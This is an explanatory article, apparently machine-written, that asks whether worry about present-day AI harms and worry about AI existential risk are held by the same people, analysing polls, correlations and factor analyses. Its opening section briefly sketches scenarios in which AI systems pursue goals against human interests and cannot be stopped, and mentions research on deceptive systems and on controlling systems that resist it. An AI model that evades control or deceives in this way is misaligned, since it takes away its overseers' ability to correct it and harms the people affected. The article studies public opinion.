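# Do concern about present-day AI harms and concern about existential risk from AI go together?

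## The two concerns and what it means for them to go together

Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. One is concern about present-day harms that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud, surveillance and job loss. The other is concern about existential risk, or x-risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Public debate often treats the two as rival positions. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, other researchers objected that its open letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms already happening. Surveys, experiments and publication records can help settle whether the two concerns are in fact opposed, but only once "going together" is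 defined.

Researchers have documented present-day harms from AI. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites three well-known findings: face-analysis software that made far more mistakes on some combinations of sex and skin colour than on others, a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for further care, and language models (the programs behind chatbots) that showed covert racism towards speakers of a dialect. Existential risk can so far be described only through scenarios. In one, AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and nobody can stop them. In another, someone uses AI to design a weapon that kills so many people that humanity never recovers. In a third, humanity survives, but a small group uses AI to make its rule permanent.

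Many possible AI disasters fall between present-day harms and existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" outcomes, with thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert can think such a catastrophe quite likely and extinction very unlikely, so answers about catastrophe cannot substitute for answers about extinction.

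A research community has formed around each concern. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community work mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. This community grew out of studies of discrimination by systems in use, and draws on critical theory and the academic study of how society and technology shape each other. The AI safety community works mainly on keeping advanced AI under control, including to reduce existential risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could cause a catastrophe unless people first learned to control it. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the concern as a set of engineering problems, such as preventing a system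 from earning a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, also heavily influenced the field.

The community a person belongs to is a poor guide to what they fear. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 72 percent dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching it to behave as intended). Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, had as their main topic biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive systems or the control of systems that might resist it. This figure probably understates how much of the research is motivated by concern about extinction, because each paper received only one main topic, so an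 interpretability paper written out of that concern counts as interpretability, and because much safety research never goes through a conference. Still, a good deal of the work called "safety" is ordinary technical work on current models.

### Why the usual labels mislead

People commonly call present-day harms "near-term" or "ethics" issues and existential risk a "long-term" or "safety" issue. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to all four words. "Near-term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can make people who care about them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the other side sound far-sighted, and it may be inaccurate too, since systems that escape control could do serious damage within a decade. "Ethics" suggests that only one camp has moral views, although longtermism,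 the view that effects on people in the far future are a key priority now, is also a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool isn't a safety issue for the people it misidentifies.

The time labels have a more serious problem than their tone. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels combine four separate things: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A present system can easily have distant effects, since an algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality for generations. Combining the four also causes people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its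 coming soon.

AI ethics and AI safety also overlap in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any recourse against automated decisions belonged almost entirely to ethics, while catastrophic risk and self-improving agents belonged to safety, but researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Bristow and colleagues note that AI ethics researchers also use the word "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Respondents may therefore interpret a survey question about "AI safety" or "existential threats" in different ways if it doesn't specify the outcome. Dividing people into two camps also leaves out those who largely dismiss both concerns, among them the "effective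 accelerationists" who campaign for faster AI development.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that the two concerns go together may mean any of these:

- (a) Many people hold each concern.
- (b) People who hold one concern are likelier than others to hold the other.
- (c) Hearing about one concern changes how much people worry about the other.
- (d) The AI ethics and AI safety communities cooperate.

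A poll of a representative sample is enough to show that many people hold each concern, but its headline percentages cannot show whether the same people hold both. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people worry about biased algorithms and 70 worry about extinction. At least 40 must then worry about both, because there are only 100 people. If exactly 40 do, people who worry about bias are less likely to fear extinction than people who do not, since 40 of the 70 who worry about bias fear extinction, compared with all 30 of the others. If 49 worry about both, knowing a person's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to the other. If all 70 do, the two groups are identical.

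The two concerns can also be very strongly linked when few people hold either, as when only 10 people in 100 hold each concern and 8 of them hold both. Evidence for claim (b) therefore has to come from surveys in which each person answers both questions, with the answers compared person by person.

Testing whether one concern influences the other requires an experiment. Researchers must randomly assign people to read about existential risk or about something else, then ask everyone about present-day harms. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, apart from luck, so a difference in their answers points to an effect of the reading. A survey taken at one moment cannot show this effect. Anxious people may worry about everything, which makes the two concerns correlate across the population, but they may still think less about biased hiring software after reading about extinction.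 The distraction hypothesis claims that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present-day harms, and knowing whether the same people hold both concerns doesn't settle whether it is true.

Cooperation is about what people do, and the evidence for it is co-authored papers, shared institutions and joint campaigns. People who hold both concerns may never work across the divide, because their training and employers keep them on one side. Others may back the same law as the other side without sharing its fears or philosophy. Bristow and colleagues point out that the two communities support many of the same policy proposals.

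A paper's silence about the other field is especially easy to misread. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and placed 95.4 percent in a category they call "disengagement". They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores are based only on the text, and a paper on a narrow technical problem may have had no reason to mention the other field. Only 32 papers confronted the other side outright, and none of these counts measures what the papers' authors worry about.

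### Correlation and factor analysis

The usual measure of a link between two answers is the correlation, r. To compute it, researchers measure how far each person's answer to each question lies above or below the average for that question, in units of the typical spread. They multiply each person's two numbers, then average the products over everyone. People who are above average on both questions, or below average on both, raise r, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. The result ranges from -1, where one answer always falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no tendency either way, to 1, where the two always rise and fall together.

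In the imaginary populations above, where 70 people hold each concern, r is about -0.43 if 40 hold both, 0 if 49 do and 1 if all 70 do. In the population where only 10 people hold each concern, r is 0.78. Correlation does not measure how many people are worried or identify causes.

Real correlations are seldom near 1. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks, and treated risks as a cluster when their ratings correlated above 0.5. Voters who thought a civilisational catastrophe likely also tended to think a financial meltdown likely, while experts judged such risks more independently. A correlation of 0.5 means that one answer accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other (0.5 squared is 0.25), so many people can be high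 on one and low on the other. A single figure for a whole population can also hide a minority with a different pattern. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticises most research on attitudes to AI for estimating average effects, which cannot reveal subgroups that combine their worries differently.

Sixteen questions produce 120 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that would produce all these correlations. Each question has a loading on a factor, which in the simplest case is its correlation with that factor. If a single factor accounts for the correlation between two questions, that correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56. When one factor reproduces the correlations well, researchers infer a general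 concern factor, a single underlying level of worry about AI that affects every answer. If worries about bias, fraud and job loss correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with worries about extinction, the analysis would need at least two factors. Factor analysis does not show what a factor represents, so a general factor might be real worry about AI, distrust of technology companies, or a habit of choosing high numbers.

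Researchers often report a related statistic, alpha, instead of this analysis, but it is weaker evidence. Alpha normally ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a set of questions works as one scale. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes an American survey with eight questions about worries over AI, each answered from 1 to 7. Their alpha was 0.87, which is high enough by ordinary standards to add the answers into one score. But eight questions reach that value with an average correlation of only about 0.46. Two separate blocks of four questions, correlating at 0.8 within each block and 0.2 between the blocks, would also produce it, so a high alpha is compatible with two quite distinct kinds of concern.

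### Likelihood, severity and priority

"Concern" can mean a judgment about how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how high it should rank among the things that need attention. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about likelihood and impact separately, and found that both voters and experts thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as loss of privacy, but much more damaging if they occurred. Whether the public appears more concerned about present-day harms or about catastrophe therefore depends on which question a survey asks.

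Some measures blend the two concerns. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assign probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 risks, then averaged the answers into a severity score for each risk. Dangerous AI capabilities and reckless competition between developers tied at 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years and competition a 16.6 percent chance, though the margins of error overlap.

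People can agree on how likely and how severe each harm is and still disagree about which should take priority. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. One person who accepts that figure may put extinction first, because 3 percent of eight billion lives is 240 million, while another may put biased policing first, because its victims are alive now, are often badly off already, and can be helped with known remedies.

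The best-known statement on existential risk from AI is only about priority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with that sentence in a July 2023 poll. Their agreement does not show how likely they thought extinction was, or how they would rank that risk against bias or job loss, which the sentence does not mention.

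Rankings have the opposite defect, since they hide how much a person worries in total. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro take the remark as a sign that AI safety discounts discrimination. By itself, though, the remark only compares the two dangers, and a person can rank one below the other and still fear both. Survey questions that ask for a ranking can make the concerns look opposed when they are not. If respondents must choose which of the two worries them more, choosing one means not choosing the other, so the correlation between them is -1 whatever people feel. Separate scales let respondents rate both concerns high, or neither.

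## American polls of autumn 2026: how many people hold each concern

For ABC News and the *Washington Post*, Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults to rate each risk separately between 9 and 13 October 2026. The research company drew them from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of AI eliminating many jobs, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 percent of growing economic inequality. Human extinction came last at 33 percent, about the same share as saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34 percent).

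Other polls also found concern about present-day harms near or above 50 percent. In March, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In an April survey of voters for Fox News, 63 percent thought AI mostly hurts privacy and 56 percent thought it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, AI harming the political process now ranks third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). British opinion on jobs looks similar. Researchers at King's College London found that 57 percent of the public expect AI to cause widespread unemployment, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

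In September 2026, several pollsters asked about AI ending humanity. The subject was getting unusual attention at the time. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just quit publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies were calling for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had followed the news of those calls. Polls from these weeks may show more concern than polls from a quieter period would.

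### How wording moves the extinction figure from 33 to 73 percent

Public First, a London research firm, asked Americans in a poll for Politico how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought this was almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together and reported that 63 percent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams.

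Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent of respondents were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The release's headline uses the total, 73 percent. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample and dates. In early summer, the magazine *The Argument* had asked registered voters whether extinction because of AI was likely, and 27 percent said yes, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

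| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Argument* (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos (ABC News) | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | Almost certain or significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
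| Same poll | | | The same, plus moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | Very concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 38% |
| Same poll | | | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

If only the strongest answers count, the three autumn polls are close, at 33, 37 and 38 percent. Most of the gap between 33 and 73 percent comes from adding people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat". Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the total. They have some concern about extinction, but a headline that counts them with the very worried overstates how intense the alarm is.

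Ipsos also asked mainly about likelihood, while Quinnipiac's question lets respondents consider severity too. Someone who gives extinction a 3 percent chance could honestly tell Ipsos that the risk is not high and tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. Quinnipiac's wording is also softer because it refers to a potential threat to human survival, which people can avert, rather than to extinction itself.

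Adding a condition to a question can also raise agreement. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the pause letter, half of American adults thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. People can agree with that even if they expect good safeguards or have mass unemployment in mind. Polls with the same headline figure can also measure different concerns. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was also 73 percent, but it was the share who worried that AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm to society, which could mean hacking or job loss as easily as extinction.

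The results of two Australian surveys are further apart than those of any of the American ones. In 2023, the polling firm Roy Morgan and the Campaign for AI Safety asked 1,481 people whether AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years, and 20 percent said yes, according to B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves*. A few months later, researchers asked 1,141 Australians whether preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Conversation's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (2024) reports that 80 percent agreed. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in a few months, and the questions differed. The later one had no twenty-year limit, covered catastrophe rather than only extinction and, like the Center for AI Safety's statement, was only about priority.

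The whole spread in either country cannot be attributed to wording, because the polls also differ in date, sampling and earlier questions. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents in one sample to different versions of the question.

### What two headline shares leave open

These figures support claim (a), that many people hold each concern, but provide very little evidence about claim (b), that people who hold one are likelier to hold the other. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of hacking and 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Because the two shares add up to 106 percent, at least 6 percent of people hold both concerns, and at most 33 percent do. If the answers were unrelated, 24 percent would hold both.

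For yes-or-no answers like these, the correlation depends only on the two shares and on b, the share of people who hold both:

r = (b − 0.73 × 0.33) / √(0.73 × 0.27 × 0.33 × 0.67)

The part under the root is 0.0436, and its square root is 0.209. If b is 0.06, r is about -0.87, and people who fear hacking would almost always be indifferent to extinction. r is zero if b is 0.24 and about +0.43 if b is 0.33. That is the highest possible correlation, because even if everyone who feared extinction also feared hacking, another 40 percent of people would fear hacking alone.

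The overlap is even less certain for job loss. Job loss worried 65 percent of respondents and extinction worried 33 percent, which adds up to only 98 percent, so it could be that no one was worried about both. Ipsos also put several of its questions to only half of the sample. If two risks went to different halves, nobody answered both questions, and the overlap can't be worked out even from the raw data.

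If two concerns are each common enough, some people must hold both. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, AP reports, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If each share is 80 percent, at least 60 percent of adults want both. Supporting a government priority is weaker than being afraid, and losing control of AI would not necessarily mean extinction, but a majority that wants action on both makes it hard to argue that the public is divided into rival camps. These shares are still compatible with any correlation between the two answers from -0.25 to 1.

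A poll that makes people choose between two worries can't show how many hold both. Quinnipiac asked which was the greater worry, and 52 percent named people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent named autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and reported the two worries separately. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worry about people using them to harm others. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so some people hold both worries, even though Quinnipiac's question would have them choose one.

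### Why party patterns are weak evidence

In the October poll, Democrats were the most likely to express each concern and Republicans the least. Sixty-six percent of Democrats, 57 percent of independents and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of growing inequality. For extinction, the shares were 40, 34 and 24 percent. Politico's poll, which sorted respondents by their 2024 presidential vote, leans in the same direction, with the three levels of risk adding up to 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right. These group results don't show whether the people who worry about inequality are the ones who worry about extinction.

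The conclusion does not follow, because two concerns can correlate almost perfectly across groups and hardly at all across individuals. Suppose, for simplicity, that the three party groups are equally large. Their averages on the two questions then correlate at more than 0.99. If the two answers are unrelated within each party, 26 percent of Democrats, 19 percent of independents and 9 percent of Republicans would hold both concerns. That is 18 percent of everybody, compared with 17 percent if the answers were unrelated across the whole population. The correlation among individuals would be about 0.04.

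The party figures are compatible with either a positive or a negative correlation between the two concerns among individuals. The correlation would be about -0.65 if the concerns overlapped as little as possible within every party, and about 0.66 if they overlapped as much as possible. Inferring a correlation among individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

The party pattern also seems to depend a good deal on current politics. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the liberal share had risen to 61 percent, while the conservative share was 44 percent. Comparing political groups in 2023 would therefore have given much weaker evidence of a link between concern about inequality and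 concern about extinction.

Democrats and Republicans have almost exactly swapped levels of trust in AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. In August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 percent, although overall public confidence had barely changed. The swap probably has more to do with the change of president and Donald Trump's support for rapid AI development than with anything people learned about the technology.

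Age patterns also differ between countries. AP found Americans under 30 more concerned about the speed of AI development than those aged 60 or over. Russians show the reverse on a related question. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,800 adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, in which 18 percent called fears of AI escaping human control definitely justified and another 41 percent somewhat justified. The combined share was 49 percent among respondents under 30 and 68 percent among those over 60.

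### The few published links between one person's answers

In September, CBS News found that people who think AI is poised to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects, while views did not closely follow age or party. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reported similar links in a March survey of 2,500 adults. Those who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want it restricted, and those who would not let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose its use in military analysis.

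This is what we would expect if people's general level of worry influenced many of their separate answers. But CBS News describes the September link without figures, and "other respects" covers much besides extinction, so the finding shows the direction of the link but not its strength.

Pollsters could do much more of this with data they already hold. Their tables usually break answers down by who the respondents are. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) is typical. It runs to 82 pages, with columns for gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. A column for people who expect AI to destroy jobs would bear directly on claim (b).

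*The Argument* did publish one overlap. In its poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance (27 percent of 6 percent). Rounding could shift these numbers, but they give no sign that expecting extinction makes a voter much more likely to list AI as a top issue. Jain's title overstates this result by saying that a quarter of voters don't care. Voters could list only two issues, so someone who cares a great deal about AI could still choose prices and health care. The comparison also isn't between extinction and present-day harms, since some of the 6 percent may have had jobs in mind.

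Roy Morgan's Australian survey comes closer to the comparison needed for claim (b). Among the 57 percent of respondents who said that AI creates more problems than it solves, 28 percent saw a risk of extinction within twenty years. Among everyone else, 10 percent did. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.22, roughly half the maximum possible when 57 percent of respondents hold the first view and 20 percent hold the second. Nearly four in five of the people who saw an extinction risk also said that AI creates more problems than it solves, but 72 percent of the people who said this saw no such risk.

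The most common reason they gave for that answer was job losses, so the question does measure present-day concerns. But a respondent who expects AI to wipe out humanity also has good reason to say that it creates more problems than it solves, even if they aren't worried about jobs. Such answers would produce part of the correlation by themselves.

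## A survey of 403 Americans on sixteen AI concerns

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans about sixteen possible problems with AI. Every participant rated every problem, so each person's ratings can be compared across problems.

Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that participants came from Positly, Clearer Thinking's platform for recruiting people to online studies. They saw one concern at a time, in random order, and rated it from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The random order kept any two concerns from always appearing next to each other, where one answer might influence the next. 200 participants were randomly assigned to read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other 203 read the same sentence plus a longer description with examples.

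The sixteen concerns included annoyances, such as low-quality AI content and students handing in AI-written essays, as well as job loss, discrimination, scams and surveillance. They also included autonomous killer drones, the possible suffering of AI systems, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities in every domain).

All 120 correlations between pairs of concerns were positive, with an average of 0.48, and all were statistically significant (p < 0.002). In a factor analysis, one factor accounted for about 50 percent of the variance in the answers, far more than any other. Travis M. infers that people have an overall level of concern about AI, the general concern factor. This level was fairly high, with three quarters of participants having an average rating above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

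### What a correlation of 0.48 amounts to

A correlation of 0.48 means that one answer accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in another. If people's worries follow a bell curve, about 66 percent of those in the more worried half on one concern would also be in the more worried half on the other, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

The 50 percent figure sounds more impressive, but it follows almost directly from the average correlation. Put all sixteen answers on a scale where each has a variance of 1, so that the total is 16, and suppose that every pair correlates at exactly 0.48. The first component is the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variance. Here it weights all of them equally, and its variance is each answer's own 1 plus its fifteen correlations with the others:

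(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 8.2 / 16 ≈ 0.51

Each of the other fifteen components would account for only about 3 percent of the variance. The factor analysis and the correlations are nearly the same result, though Travis M. presents them as two tests that support the same conclusion.

### How a concern can rank thirteenth and still correlate

Misinformation, including deepfakes, worried participants most, followed by scams, authoritarian control, job loss and concentration of power. Discrimination ranked tenth, inequality eleventh and superintelligence thirteenth, above only low-quality content, relationships with AI and AI suffering. A reader's comment on a forum version of the study, *What concerns people about AI*, lists some of the averages: 3.2 for misinformation, 2.8 for job loss and 2.24 for low-quality content. The average for superintelligence must be between 2.24 and about 2.7, so it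 is still above "somewhat concerned". Its exact rank is uncertain because the margins of error of many neighbouring concerns overlap.

Misinformation also came first in a newer poll. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,519 respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82 percent about job loss and 81 percent about bias.

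A concern can rank low and still correlate strongly with others, because r depends only on how far each person's rating lies from the average for that concern. If three people rate misinformation 4, 3 and 2, and superintelligence 3, 2 and 1, all three worry less about superintelligence, yet r is 1. In the survey, AI suffering had by far the lowest average of the sixteen concerns but still correlated positively with all the others.

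A concern can also rank low while many people support acting on it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63 percent of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

### What the average leaves open about superintelligence

The best test of whether the two concerns go together would be the correlations between concern about superintelligence and concerns about bias, inequality and job loss. Travis M. plots these three in a chart with all the others but discusses the 120 correlations only as a group. The group figures imply that each of the three is positive and at least about 0.15, the minimum for a p-value below 0.002 with 403 participants. On this evidence alone, any of them could be weak.

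The average correlation could be 0.48 even if concern about superintelligence were only weakly correlated with the other concerns. Suppose superintelligence correlated at only 0.2 with each of the other fifteen concerns, while those fifteen correlated with one another at 0.52. The average would still be (15 × 0.2 + 105 × 0.52) / 120 = 0.48, and the first component would carry 52 percent of the variance. This case is deliberately unfavourable, but both headline results would look the same.

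It would also be hard to find a separate existential-risk factor in this list with factor analysis, because a factor needs several related questions and superintelligence is the only one of the sixteen concerns that clearly brings up the end of humanity. The choice of questions matters, since researchers in Zurich found two factors rather than one with a different set.

Even the superintelligence question covers more than extinction. Its short definition describes an AI that gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The longer description first mentions one person using such a system to control the world, then a system that nobody can control, and finally the destruction of all life. Someone who fears concentrated power could rate this concern highly without expecting extinction. Concentration of power is also a separate item on the list, so the overlap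 would raise the correlation between the two items. Clearer Thinking could check how much the mention of extinction matters by comparing the correlations in the two description groups.

### Surveys with a direct question about existential threats

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides a better test, although its subject is support for military AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for the study in early 2026. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, that AI will help parties manipulate voters, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

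The published spreads of the answers let us calculate their average correlation. When answers rise and fall together, people's averages over the four statements vary more than if the answers were unrelated. In Britain, the standard deviation (the typical spread) was about 1.4 for each statement. If the answers were unrelated, the standard deviation of people's averages would be about 0.72. It was actually 1.12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

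*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, the American survey of eight worries about AI, covered deepfakes, scams, job loss and over-policing. Its closest question to existential risk was about robots becoming sentient, which many people might find disturbing for reasons other than existential risk.

| Study | Participants | Question closest to extinction | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
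| Travis M. | 403 Americans | Superintelligence | 0.48 |
| Jungherr and colleagues, France | 1,000 | Unchecked AI as an existential threat | 0.53 |
| Same survey, Britain | 1,000 | Same | 0.48 |
| Same survey, Germany | 1,000 | Same | 0.39 |
| *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* | 1,330 Americans | Robots becoming sentient | 0.46 |

Only the first average comes directly from a publication. The others follow from published spreads or alpha, so they are approximate.

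One weakly related question is much easier to miss in a list of sixteen than in a list of four. Suppose no two of the other three statements correlated above 0.7, which would be high for single survey questions. The existential statement's average correlation with them must then have been at least 0.26 in Britain and 0.36 in France, though the minimum for Germany is only 0.09. The true figures are probably much closer to the averages in the table than to these minimums.

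The existential statement also drew the strongest agreement of the four in Britain and France. It averaged 5.60 in Britain, compared with 5.36 for unemployment. In the American study, by contrast, superintelligence ranked near the bottom. The word "unchecked" probably explains part of the difference, because that condition makes a statement easier to agree with. The typical correlation was nearly the same in both studies, even though the averages differed a great deal.

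Psychological scales for AI anxiety are less useful here. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes one with 21 questions and an alpha of 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between questions. Its four parts cover learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, social effects such as dependence, and unease about humanoid machines. None of them covers extinction, so a high score doesn't show that someone holds both concerns.

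### How much comes from habits of answering

All sixteen questions in the Clearer Thinking study used the same scale, and a higher number always meant more concern. Response-style bias, the habit of choosing high or low numbers regardless of the question, would therefore raise every correlation.

If the habit accounted for 15 percent of the variance in each answer and had nothing to do with real worry, it would add 0.15 to each correlation, and the concerns themselves would correlate at (0.48 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 0.39. To explain the whole result, it would have to account for 48 percent of the variance in every answer, which seems too much. Random error, such as slight changes in people's ratings from day to day, weakens correlations instead. If repeated ratings of the same concern correlated at 0.7, the underlying concerns would correlate at 0.48 / 0.7, or about 0.69. So it isn't clear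 whether 0.48 is too high or too low.

There is some direct evidence that question format affects how closely answers are linked. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* reanalyses answers from 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center recruited by random sampling. Six questions about present-day harms shared a five-point scale, and three broader questions had other formats. Cramér's V, a measure of association between categorical answers that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 among the six concerns, but only from 0.09 to 0.27 between those six and the other three. Part of the drop reflects the subject matter, since one of the three was about regulation and another about trust. But answers to questions with the same format also remained linked within the groups into which the researchers had sorted people, as we would expect if people tend to answer questions of the same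 format in a similar way.

The groups seem to differ mainly in how concerned they were overall. About 89 percent of adults belonged to one of three groups, whose members typically said they were "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" concerned, respectively, about all six issues. The remaining 11 percent gave more scattered answers and were the least worried. No group was alarmed about bias but calm about job loss. The survey had no question about extinction, so it cannot show whether that concern fits the same pattern.

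Some of the general factor may have little to do with AI. The most alarmed group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on local roads as most serious, though the differences were small. On a three-point scale where 1 means a major problem, phone use while driving averaged 1.19 in the most alarmed group and 1.45 in the least worried one. The researchers attribute this pattern to worldviews that make people see many kinds of hazard as threatening. Some respondents' habit of giving strong answers would also produce it, although the driving questions used a different scale.

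For the nine-country survey, Ipsos removed 1,388 people who had rushed or had given identical answers down a whole grid of questions. Those correlations therefore can't be explained by the crudest form of agreeing with every statement, but a milder tendency to agree may remain. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People who saw more benefits were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some people regard military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. A tendency to agree with survey statements would produce the same combination of answers.

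The American sample is small, but with 403 people the margin of error for a correlation of 0.48 runs only from about 0.40 to 0.55. A bigger worry is that people who sign up for online studies may differ from everyone else, and 74 percent of the participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. Such differences usually distort averages more than correlations, though, and the surveys in the table found similar correlations in samples recruited differently.

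### Politics, spirituality and particular concerns

Even if people who worry more about one AI risk tend to worry more about others, particular concerns can have their own sources. Travis M. found that more conservative participants were less concerned about inequality (r = -0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = -0.16), but conservatism had no notable link with concern about superintelligence or any of the other thirteen issues. More spiritual participants were more concerned about superintelligence (r = 0.20), killer drones, relationships with AI and AI suffering, but not notably more concerned about bias or job loss.

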